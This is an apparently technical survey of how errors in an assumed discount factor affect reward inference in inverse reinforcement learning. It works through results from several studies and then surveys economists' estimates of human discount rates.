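The opposite mismatch may be more common in practice, because people are often short-sighted and learners tend to assume that people plan well. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the reward itself, as the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters θ. Unlike a STARC distance, this measure also counts harmless differences, such as a change of scale, and they suggest trying better measures in future work.

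They measure the error in the behavioural model by its KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy. This is 0 if the model gives every action its correct probability, and it grows as the model's probabilities get further from the correct ones. They mainly ask whether a small divergence guarantees a small error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a tiny divergence between the learner's model and the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the actions with the highest reward are near 1 when θ is close to 1 and near 0 when θ is close to 0. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the true θ is almost 0, and the demonstrator has a quirk that makes actions in a tiny interval around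 1 a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the demonstrator will still almost never choose an action inside it, so the divergence is tiny.

The example depends on a very unlucky sample, in which the learner sees exactly the action that the demonstrator's quirk affects, even though the demonstrator rarely takes it. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice. More data would also correct the mistake, because the demonstrator chooses low numbers somewhat more often than high ones, as the learner's model predicts when θ is close to 0. A wrong discount factor is a different problem, because the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe remains even when the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy.

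### A guarantee and the condition it needs

Hong and colleagues also prove a positive result. It requires the learner's model to be strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least some positive number c. They impose the same condition on the demonstrator's policy. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

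(2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence at the true parameters, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits.

With plenty of data, the learner chooses the parameters that make its model fit the behaviour best. The true parameters fit worse than a perfect model by exactly D, so the learner's choice can fit better than the true parameters by at most D. If the true parameters are a distance x from the learner's choice, they must fit worse by at least cx²/2 because of the curvature. So cx²/2 is at most D, which means x² is at most 2D/c.

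For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that

D ≤ 2|A|R_max × |γ_L − γ_D| / ((1−γ_L)(1−γ_D)).

The error in the reward therefore shrinks to zero as the error in γ does, but the constants can be very large. The gridworlds used to test the result have five actions, a largest reward of 3, and a learner's discount factor of 0.98. If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.97, the bound on D is 500. The learner's estimate of the one unknown reward can be off by at most 2, a squared error of 4, so the guarantee is informative only if c is above 250.

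The condition on the curvature is also demanding. Hong and colleagues explain it intuitively as requiring that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become attractive again as the reward rises further. They give a counterexample, a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is low or high but not in between. Taken literally, the condition also fails in any state where θ has no effect on the demonstrator's choice, although the proof needs the curvature only on average over the observed choices.

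Most importantly for discounting, the condition rules out the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's theorem. In the three-state example, the learner had to infer two rewards on the detour, u and v, and every pair with u + 0.91v = 1.8 predicted the same behaviour. If θ consists of u and v, the model fits equally well everywhere on this line, so the fit has no curvature along it and c can't be positive. Hong and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases by assuming that only one set of parameters fits the behaviour best, because they regard ambiguity as a separate issue. When the discount factor is wrong, however, this ambiguity turns a small error in the model into a large error in the reward.

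### Tests with a short-sighted demonstrator

In Hong and colleagues' gridworld tests, the learner infers only one reward. On a grid of 8 by 4 cells, the agent can head for a distant goal with a reward of 3 or settle at a nearer "waypoint" with a reward of 1. It can also get trapped in lava, where it earns nothing. The agent moves in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner assumes a noisily rational demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.98 and considers 64 possible values for the goal's reward, between 1 and 4. The demonstrator is noisy in the way the learner expects but has a lower discount factor. Hong and colleagues calculated how often the demonstrator would visit each cell, so the results contain no sampling error.

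Demonstrators with lower discount factors preferred the waypoint more strongly. In all three layouts tested, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence between the model and the demonstrator, but less than proportionally. A small error in γ led to a small error in the reward.

This agrees with the earlier analysis of learners that infer only one reward. Such a learner has no second reward to offset the first, and the limits of 1 and 4 rule out extreme values here. The test therefore lacks both features that make small errors in γ dangerous.

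Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people landing a spacecraft in a game, and trained a policy to imitate them. The learner inferred the position of the landing pad. Its estimates improved as its behavioural model was made more like the human policy, which suggests that better models help with real people too. But the players' main mistake was to misjudge gravity, so the experiment doesn't show how errors about time preference affect the inferred reward.

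### When the learner knows that the horizon is short

A short-sighted demonstrator can reveal more about its reward than a far-sighted one if the learner knows how short-sighted it is. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with various biases and tested how well a learner could infer their rewards with and without a correct model of the bias. They modelled short-sightedness either as a low discount factor or as a fixed number of planning steps, after which the demonstrator ignores all rewards.

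The learner begins with a list of possible rewards and works out how probable each one is given the demonstrator's behaviour. Its score is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward, so lower is better. One set of experiments used 64 possible rewards, so a learner that ignored the behaviour and considered them all equally likely would have a log loss of log 64, or 4.16.

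These experiments used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps at a time. When it knew the demonstrator's bias and had enough data, it did better with a biased demonstrator than with a perfectly rational one, at some strength of every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses. The types that helped included hyperbolic discounting and both kinds of short-sightedness.

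A learner can sometimes infer more about the reward from a short-sighted demonstrator than from a rational one. One example is a small grid with a large reward of 4, a smaller reward worth either 0 or 1, and a hole that the agent must avoid. A rational demonstrator walks around the hole to the large reward in both cases, so a learner can't infer the smaller reward's value from its path. A demonstrator that plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. It behaves worse, but a learner that knows about the five-step limit can tell the two cases apart.

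Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed, and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. They tried two inference methods. One gave a probability for each reward, which they scored by log loss. The other gave a single estimate, which they scored by its cosine similarity to the true reward and by the normalised return from optimising it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of reward weights are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles.

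| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A log loss of 0.690 corresponds to a probability of about 50% for the true reward. With a horizon of 7 steps, the probability was 25%, no better than guessing among the four rewards, because the driver behaved in much the same way under all of them, merging between two other cars. With the shorter horizons, a driver who cared enough about speed would instead overtake by going off the road, so the learner could infer something about the reward.

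The table also shows that a more accurate reward estimate doesn't always earn a higher return. The estimate from the 3-step driver was almost perfect, but optimising it earned a lower return than optimising the estimate from the 5-step driver. The estimate from the 7-step driver had little in common with the true reward, yet its return was only about 9% lower than that of the 3-step driver's estimate.

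### When the learner doesn't know

Chan and colleagues found that when the learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, as most learners do by default, this did much more harm than any of the biases did when the learner modelled them correctly. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrator. This can happen because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for one that treats 64 rewards as equally likely.

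On the small grid, for instance, a demonstrator that plans at most four steps ahead may not see the large reward, so it walks to the smaller one, the only reward within its horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the demonstrator compared the two rewards and that the nearer one can't be worth much less. Each further trajectory of this kind makes the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

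This comparison changes more than the horizon, because the Boltzmann model also assumes a different amount of noise from the demonstrator's. Chan and colleagues ran a more direct test in which the learner knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength, such as a discount factor that was too high or too low. In many cases, it still did much better than a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The inferred reward was also more accurate than under the Boltzmann model when the learner assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness, either a low discount factor for a demonstrator that planned a fixed number of steps ahead or the other way round.

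A rough estimate of someone's horizon may therefore be much better than assuming that they plan perfectly apart from some noise. However, like Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, these experiments limited the learner to a short list of moderate rewards that included the true one, so it couldn't infer the large offsetting rewards that make small errors in γ dangerous. Chan and colleagues also note that benefiting from a demonstrator's irrationality, rather than just limiting the damage, still requires a precise model of it.

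### Learning how the demonstrator plans

A learner could try to infer how the demonstrator plans instead of assuming a particular bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

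The simulations tested two versions of the learner. In the first, the network learned from 7,000 gridworlds in which the demonstrator's reward was known, and the learner then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, none of the rewards were known. The learner started with a network trained on simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and its reward estimates together to fit the demonstrator's behavior. This version relies on the demonstrator being close to optimal.

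The gridworlds had 14 by 14 cells, seven of which contained rewards. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each learner's inferred reward and scored the learner by the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They compared the two versions with networks trained to plan like an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, and with a learner that used an exact planning algorithm for a near-optimal agent instead of a network. The table shows the results for four demonstrators without noise. The myopic demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead, and the naive and sophisticated ones discount hyperbolically.

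| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimality | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Myopic | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 96.7% |

The last column shows the effect of an unrecognised short horizon most clearly. With the exact planner, the score was 98.1% for the optimal demonstrator and 87.5% for the myopic one. Hyperbolic discounting lowered the score by only one or two percentage points. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works well as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best reward, because once its location is known, a planner can go there and stay. A myopic demonstrator may never reach that reward.

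Learning how the demonstrator plans did not help with the myopic demonstrator in the table, but it did help when that demonstrator's choices were also noisy. In that case, the learned versions scored 95.6% with some rewards known and 91.9% with none, compared with 77.7% for the network that assumed optimality and 90.8% for the one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, half of them noisy, the two learned versions scored 89.5% and 86.4%, against 67.0% and 79.7% for the fixed assumptions. But the networks were imprecise planners, and for demonstrators without noise, this lowered the scores more than learning the bias raised them. The exact planner scored higher than both learned versions in every row of the table, although it modelled none of the biases.

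### Predicting actions and recovering rewards

Shah and colleagues also measured how often each learner predicted the demonstrator's actions in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls. This score and the reward score sometimes ranked the learners differently. One learner adjusted the network and the rewards together without first training the network on optimal agents. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions, more than any other learner, but its inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of actions, but its rewards earned 98.1%. For the myopic demonstrator, the first learner predicted 62.8% of actions and its rewards earned 2.6%, while the exact planner predicted 20.4% and its rewards earned 87.5%.

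A learner can predict actions well with a useless reward because errors in the reward and in the planning can cancel, just as errors in the reward and the discount factor can. In the extreme case, a network that minimizes reward, given the correct reward with all its signs reversed, predicts exactly the same actions as a correct planner with the correct reward. Low accuracy doesn't always mean the reward is bad, either. Shah and colleagues point out that several actions are often equally good in these gridworlds, so a learner can choose well and still fail to match the demonstrator.

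The error counts in Xu and colleagues' experiments may have the same weakness. In an open grid with nine actions per cell, several routes to a goal are often equally short, and a learner that takes a different one from the demonstrator adds to its error count without losing any return. The γ_L that minimises the count may therefore differ from the one that earns the most true reward, and from the one that recovers the reward most accurately.

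## Can the discount factor be learned from the behaviour itself?

If the reward could be anything, one demonstrator's behaviour in one environment fits every discount factor equally well. To estimate γ_D, a learner needs some prior information about the reward, or must compare behaviour across several situations or people.

### One demonstrator fits every discount factor

The maximum causal entropy model shows this most directly. Its choice probabilities satisfy α log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α) is the value of state s and α is the weight on the entropy bonus. Since Q_soft(s,a) is the expected immediate reward r(s,a) plus γE[V(s')], it follows that

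r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The behaviour determines only the first term on the right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any function V, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. They treat γ as known, but their theorem holds for every γ in [0, 1), so a learner that doesn't know γ can't rule out any of these values.

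Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward α log π(a|s), which doesn't contain γ. In the three-state example, suppose the demonstrator has γ_D = 0.9 and α = 1, and the rewards are 1 for the direct move and 0 then 2 for the detour. The demonstrator then takes the detour 69% of the time. Rewards of −1.17 for the direct move, −0.37 for the first step of the detour and 0 for the second produce the same choice probabilities at every discount factor. With those rewards, even a learner that knew the reward exactly could not work out γ from the behaviour.

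With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to infer, and the policy provides 300 independent numbers. That leaves 100 unknowns when γ is known and 101 when it isn't. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the ambiguity in the reward by using a least-squares rule to pick one representative reward, and gives guarantees for estimating it from limited data. Such a rule doesn't determine γ, because it only chooses among the rewards that fit the policy for a given γ.

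Requiring rewards to depend only on the state the agent reaches doesn't help identify the discount factor either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner can still compensate for a wrong discount factor by adding (γ_D − γ_L)V(s') to the reward for reaching s'.

### The same problem in economics

Economists reached this result earlier, through models of dynamic discrete choice, which describe decisions such as when to replace a bus engine. Each option has a utility that depends on the current state, plus a random shock that the decision-maker sees and the economist doesn't. Under the usual assumption about how the shocks are distributed, the choice probabilities are the same as in the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1.

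Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices alone don't identify the discount factor in these models. According to *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020), researchers therefore usually fix it at a plausible value such as 0.95 or assume a particular formula for utility, often with little economic justification for either. Choice data can't show that a fixed value is wrong, because some utility function would always fit the choices.

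### Changing the future without changing the present

Many economists have tried to get around this by looking for something that changes a person's future rewards but not their current ones. How strongly the person responds should then depend on how much they care about the future.

Suppose the learner knows that the detour's late reward is 2, but doesn't know the reward u for its first step. It observes the demonstrator in two versions of the environment. The late reward arrives one step after the first move in one version and two steps after it in the other. With γ_D = 0.9, the detour is worth u + 1.8 in the first version and u + 1.62 in the second. The learner can infer the drop of 0.18 from the change in the demonstrator's choices, and u cancels, leaving

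2γ − 2γ² = 0.18.

This equation has two solutions, 0.9 and 0.1. A demonstrator with γ_D = 0.1 would value the late reward at 0.2 in the first version and 0.02 in the second, which is also a drop of 0.18. The drop is small for the patient demonstrator because another step of delay reduces the reward's value by only 10%, and it is small for the impatient one because the late reward had little value to begin with.

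A third version, with a delay of three steps, would distinguish between the two discount factors. The value would fall by a further 0.162 if γ_D is 0.9, but by only 0.018 if it is 0.1. The learner also wouldn't need to know the late reward, because the second drop divided by the first equals γ_D (for example, 0.162/0.18 = 0.9).

Abbring and Daljord analyse the general problem. They make two assumptions about the reward. The first is that some reference action a₀, such as doing nothing, has a reward of 0 in every state. The formula for r then gives

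V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s') | s, a₀],

which determines V for any given γ. This removes the freedom that potential shaping normally allows. The second assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is that some other action a has the same reward in two different states, x and y. (Their version also allows two different actions.) Subtracting the formula for a₀ from the formula for a in each state, and then subtracting y from x, gives

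log[π(a|x)/π(a₀|x)] − log[π(a|y)/π(a₀|y)] = γ × (D(x) − D(y)),

where D(s) = E[V(s') | s, a] − E[V(s') | s, a₀] is the amount by which choosing a instead of a₀ raises the expected value of the next state.

The left-hand side can be calculated from the observed choices, and γ is the only unknown on the right. But V depends on γ, so D does too, and more than one γ may solve the equation. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, the agent takes action a 50% of the time in x and 49% of the time in y, which makes the left-hand side 0.04. Both 0.34 and 0.95 solve the equation. D(x) − D(y) is about 0.12 when γ is 0.34 and about 0.04 when γ is 0.95, so multiplying it by γ gives the same result. But the implied reward for action a is about 0.08 in the first case and about 0.28 in the second.

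Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, only a finite number of solutions lie below any limit short of 1. There is at most one solution if taking a₀ in the next period wipes out the effect of the current choice. Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, has this feature, because replacing an engine resets its mileage to zero whatever he chose the period before. But the exclusion restriction requires that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord concede is questionable.

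### Estimates from the field

Some real situations fit the idea better. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of prescription drug insurance in the United States in which patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost until total spending reached $5,726. A patient who looks ahead will start to cut back before reaching $2,510, while one who doesn't will cut back only afterwards. The exclusion restriction is that the benefit of a given drug to the patient doesn't depend on past spending, which seems reasonable.

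De Groote and Verboven (2019), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, applied the same idea to solar panels. The programme they studied subsidised the panels' future electricity production instead of their installation. They estimated the discount factor from how demand responded to changes in the expected future benefits. Adoption was massive, but households discounted the future benefits significantly. They conclude that subsidising installation would have promoted the panels at a much lower cost to the public budget.

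This kind of estimate can't easily distinguish impatience from doubt that the subsidy will last. A household that thought the subsidy had a 5% chance of ending each year would discount it in the same way as a less patient household. The difference may not matter for predicting demand under the same programme, but it matters for inferring what people value, because the doubtful household might care about the future as much as anyone.

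The estimates also depend on the assumption about the reference action. If doing nothing is more pleasant in some states than in others, the equation for γ is wrong, and the mistake may not show in the choices. The estimates depend on the assumed distribution of the shocks too. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that every discount factor fits the data again if this distribution is left almost unrestricted.

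Researchers can sometimes detect when an exclusion restriction fails. If no γ between 0 and 1 solves the equation, at least one of the assumptions is false. Researchers with several restrictions can also check them against each other, since the true γ must satisfy all of them.

Machine learning researchers more often restrict the form of the reward. In the earlier corridor example, the only reward was a prize at the end, so we could infer γ from how quickly the advantage of stepping forward shrinks with distance from the prize. But if the demonstrator might also enjoy or dislike particular parts of the corridor, any γ could explain the same choices.

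The same applies to methods that estimate the reward and the discount factor together. Giwa and Lee, among others, have worked on such methods, and Xu and colleagues used cross-validation to estimate both. If a method of this kind selects one γ over another using data from one demonstrator in one environment, the choice must come from its restrictions on the reward, its rule for choosing among rewards, or chance variation in a small sample.

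### Two demonstrators with known discount factors

Observing two people who share a reward but differ in patience can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose a second demonstrator in the three-state environment has the same rewards as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. The detour is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to this demonstrator, the same as the direct move, so it takes each half the time. A learner that knows both discount factors and the reward for the direct move now has two equations for the rewards on the detour:

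u + 0.9v = 1.8 and u + 0.5v = 1.

The only solution is u = 0 and v = 2, which is correct. Rewards of −88.2 and 100 also explain the first demonstrator's choices, but they would make the detour worth −38.2 to the second, who would then almost never take it.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Both demonstrators' policies must satisfy the formula for r with the same reward, so

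α log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = α log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

for every state and action. The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two demonstrators, who may also face different transition probabilities. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S| × |A| equations for 2|S| unknown values. Adding a constant to every reward changes nobody's behaviour, so the best a learner can hope for is to recover the reward up to a constant.

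Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that one can check on a computer. For each action a, write the block of rows

[I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)],

where I is the identity matrix and T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the two demonstrators' tables of transition probabilities under that action. Stack the blocks for all actions into one matrix. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, meaning its number of independent rows, is 2|S| − 1.

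If both demonstrators act in the same environment, the condition no longer depends on the values of γ₁ and γ₂, as long as they differ. It requires only that the actions have sufficiently varied effects. Specifically, a function of the next state must be constant if, from each current state, its expected value is the same under every action. Rolland and colleagues found that a 100-cell gridworld met this condition, and they recovered its reward up to a constant from demonstrators who differed only in their discount factors.

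The condition fails whenever the state includes something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. Observing more demonstrators cannot reveal whether they like sunny days, because this preference never affects their choices. Not knowing this is harmless unless a later agent can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues also show that a learner can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. In a windy gridworld, four demonstrators who had faced different wind patterns were enough to predict the best policy under another pattern.

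### How much a second demonstrator protects the learner

A second demonstrator also protects against small errors in γ, provided the two differ enough in patience. If the true discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5 but the learner assumes 0.91 for the first, it infers rewards of 0.02 and 1.95, which are nearly right. With only the first demonstrator, the same error was consistent with rewards that reversed the policy ordering. This result doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which concerns a learner that observes a single policy.

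Comparing two demonstrators gives little protection against wrong assumptions about their discount factors if the two are almost equally patient. Suppose their discount factors are 0.90 and 0.89, and they value the detour at 1.80 and 1.78. A learner that assumes 0.90 and 0.91 treats the second demonstrator as the more patient one, even though that demonstrator values the detour less. It therefore infers a reward of 3.6 for the first step and −2 for the second, which gets the sign of the late reward wrong.

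Sampling error causes a similar problem. Even if the learner knows both discount factors exactly, an error of 0.01 in the second demonstrator's value for the detour changes the inferred late reward by 1, which is half the true reward. The learner would need to observe about 46,000 choices to estimate that value with a standard error of 0.01.

### When the discount factors are unknown

Learners rarely know the demonstrators' discount factors, and Yao and colleagues examine what happens when a learner assumes the wrong ones. If the environment meets a rank condition like the one above, either no reward reproduces all the policies, or exactly one does (up to a constant), and that reward may be wrong. If the condition fails, many rewards may fit the policies.

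The three-state environment illustrates the second possibility. The true discount factors are again 0.9 and 0.5, and the true rewards on the detour are 0 and 2. The table shows what the learner infers under different assumptions.

| Assumed for the first demonstrator | Assumed for the second | First step (u) | Second step (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1.78 |
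| 0.90 | 0.80 | −5.4 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | −70.2 | 80 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.8 | −2 |

Every row predicts both demonstrators' choices perfectly, but the last row reverses which of them is more patient. In that row, the detour begins with a reward and ends with a penalty, so impatience explains the first demonstrator's preference for it.

More demonstrators don't help in this environment, because each one adds one observation, how often it takes the detour, and one unknown, its own discount factor. In an environment with choices in many states, each demonstrator adds many observations but still only one unknown, so the data should eventually rule out most combinations of reward and discount factors.

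Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated tasks, with three demonstrators in each. For each task, they tried all of the roughly one million combinations of discount factors between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. In every task, a reward that reproduced all three policies existed only when the discount factors were exactly right. When they used only two demonstrators in the simplest task, every pair of distinct discount factors had a reward that reproduced both policies. About 40% of these rewards led to less than half of the achievable return in new versions of the task.

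The result with three demonstrators is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the true combination is the only solution. The true discount factors were all multiples of 0.01, so the grid search was bound to include them. Another exact solution would probably fall between grid points, where the search would miss it.

### Estimating the reward and the discount factors together

Yao and colleagues also developed two algorithms for finding a shared reward and a separate discount factor for each demonstrator. In both, an outer search proposes a set of discount factors, and an inner step looks for the best reward given that set. The outer search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses what to try next based on the results so far.

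One of Yao and colleagues' algorithms extends Ng and Russell's linear-programming method and is for demonstrators who never make mistakes. It first finds where a reward could make each demonstrator's action strictly better than the alternatives. It then maximises the smallest margin by which those actions beat the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. The obvious extension would maximise the total margin instead, but in the simplest task this gave the three demonstrators discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, so it treated two with different policies as equally patient.

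The other algorithm uses the maximum causal entropy model. For a given set of discount factors, it looks for the most random policies that match the demonstrators' discounted visits to each kind of state. With a single known γ, learners usually look instead for the reward that makes the observed choices most likely, which is an easier problem. This works because strong duality guarantees that the two problems have matching solutions.

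Yao and colleagues prove that strong duality fails when the learner also chooses γ. In the likelihood problem, a choice made at step t contributes γᵗ times the logarithm of its probability, which is negative. Lowering γ gives later choices less weight, so it can raise the score without improving the predictions. The true reward and discount factors are therefore generally not the best solution. (The printed proof gives this effect the wrong sign, but the conclusion requires only that it be nonzero.) The algorithm avoids the problem by fixing the discount factors before solving for the reward, then checking how closely the resulting policies match the demonstrators'.

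In the simplest task, demonstrators choose between a quick reward and slower routes that earn more. In the "big-small" task, a small reward is close by and a large one is far away. In the "cliff" task, a risky route along a cliff leads to a large reward. The table shows the discount factors that the entropy algorithm inferred and the average share of the achievable return lost when using its rewards in 100 random variants of each task.

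| Task | True discount factors | Inferred discount factors | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 21% |
| Big-small | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 4% |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0% |

(For the lowest value in the big-small task, Yao and colleagues give 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.)

Yao and colleagues emphasise that the algorithm ranked the demonstrators correctly by patience every time. The values it inferred were less accurate. In the simplest task, the true horizons were about 1.4, 2 and 20 steps, and the inferred ones were 2.1, 5.6 and 50.

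None of the nine estimates was too low. This may be because the algorithm's objective rewards randomness summed over time, and a higher γ makes that sum larger. The algorithm accepts policies that match the demonstrators' within some tolerance, so it can choose discount factors that are too high, which it couldn't do if only the true ones fit. Any learner working from a limited sample of choices would need a similar tolerance, so the exact uniqueness found in the grid search may be of little use in practice.

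The linear-programming algorithm lost under 1% of the achievable return in the simplest task, about 4% in big-small and none in cliff. It has less information about γ because an error-free demonstrator's policy usually stays the same over a range of discount factors. In the simplest task, the quick reward is the best choice for any γ up to about 0.43, so even knowing the true reward would only narrow that demonstrator's discount factor to this range.

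### Whether demonstrators share a reward

These methods for several demonstrators all assume that the demonstrators have the same reward. If they don't, the learner may mistake a difference in taste for a difference in patience. Suppose both demonstrators in the three-state environment have a discount factor of 0.9, but the late reward is worth 2 to the first and only 1.11 to the second. The second values the detour at 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, just like the impatient demonstrator in the earlier example. A learner that assumes a shared reward can fit both perfectly by giving the second a discount factor of 0.5. It would then conclude that the second values the late reward as much as the first does but is too impatient to wait for it.

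Yao and colleagues mention intensive care, where doctors differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. They interpret faster weaning as a sign of a shorter planning horizon, but a doctor who weans quickly may instead be more worried about the harm that ventilators do, or less worried about having to put a patient back on one. Yao and colleagues describe their assumption of a shared reward as a first step and leave the case where both rewards and horizons differ to future work.

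One way to avoid this assumption is to observe the same person in several environments, as Rolland and colleagues suggest. The example with three delays did this, and it recovered γ without comparing people. But it still assumed that the delay itself was neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Suppose each step of waiting has a reward of −0.1. As the delay grows from one step to two to three, the value of the detour falls from 1.8 to 1.53 to 1.287. The second drop is still 0.9 times the first, so the learner infers the right discount factor. But if it assumes that waiting has a reward of 0, it infers a late reward of 3 instead of 2, and a reward of −0.9 for the first step instead of 0.

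## Human time preferences and what they do to inferred values

A learner that can't recover γ_D from behaviour has to get it elsewhere, and the obvious source is research on human patience. Economists have spent about forty years measuring how people discount the future, but their estimates differ so much that a learner relying on them could easily misjudge the value of a long-term goal by a factor of several.

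### From an annual rate to a discount factor

Economists usually express impatience as an annual discount rate ρ. Someone with a rate of 5% is indifferent between 100 now and 105 in a year. If one step of the learner's model lasts Δ years, the matching discount factor is

γ = 1/(1+ρ)^Δ.

| Annual rate | γ for yearly steps | γ for monthly steps | γ for daily steps | Weight on a reward ten years away |
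|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | 0.9959 | 0.99987 | 0.61 |
| 17% | 0.855 | 0.9870 | 0.99957 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 0.769 | 0.9784 | 0.99928 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.556 | 0.9522 | 0.99839 | 0.003 |

With monthly steps, the discount factors for annual discount rates of 5% and 30% differ by less than 0.02, but the weights they give to an outcome ten years away differ by a factor of about 8.5. Suppose someone is just willing to give up 100 now for an outcome ten years away. A learner that assumes a 5% rate infers that the outcome is worth 163 to them when it arrives, while one that assumes 30% infers 1,379. The two inferred values would differ by only 24% for an outcome one year away, but by a factor of about 600 for one thirty years away.

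By the same conversion, a γ of 0.99 implies an annual rate of 1% with yearly steps, 13% with monthly steps and about 3,800% with daily steps.

### How economists measure impatience

In most experiments, people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. A typical choice, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, is between $500 today and $550 in 12 months. If only impatience matters, anyone who takes the $500 has an annual discount rate of at least 10%. Varying the later sum narrows the range. Some experimenters instead ask people to name the later sum that would be just as good, which gives an exact rate.

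Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 estimates from 56 studies. The lowest annual rate was −40% and the highest 1,370%. The mean of 80% was higher than the median of 37% because a minority of very high estimates pulled it up.

The mean may also be too high because of selective reporting. Noisy experiments sometimes give rates that are far too high and sometimes rates below zero. Researchers tend to distrust a negative rate and leave it out, but they keep a very high one because it looks less obviously wrong. Matousek and colleagues found that less precise estimates tended to be higher, as one would expect from selective reporting. Their main corrections gave mean rates between 15% and 33%, and they preferred 33% as the most cautious correction.

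The pattern could have causes other than selective reporting. Many experiments never offer a choice that could reveal a negative discount rate, and many measure low rates more precisely than high ones. An outcome ten years away has about 20 times as much weight at an annual rate of 33% as at 80%, so the decision whether to correct for selective reporting can affect the value a learner infers more than confusing 5% with 30% does.

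Matousek and colleagues found higher discount rates in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and among students than in broader samples. They found no systematic difference between real and hypothetical payments.

Discount rates inferred from large real decisions vary similarly widely. When the United States military was shrinking in the early 1990s, it offered more than 65,000 people who were leaving a choice between a lump sum and an annuity, a series of yearly payments. Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, calculated that the break-even discount rate, at which the two options are equally good, was above 17%. Anyone with a discount rate below the break-even rate should have taken the annuity, but most people took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

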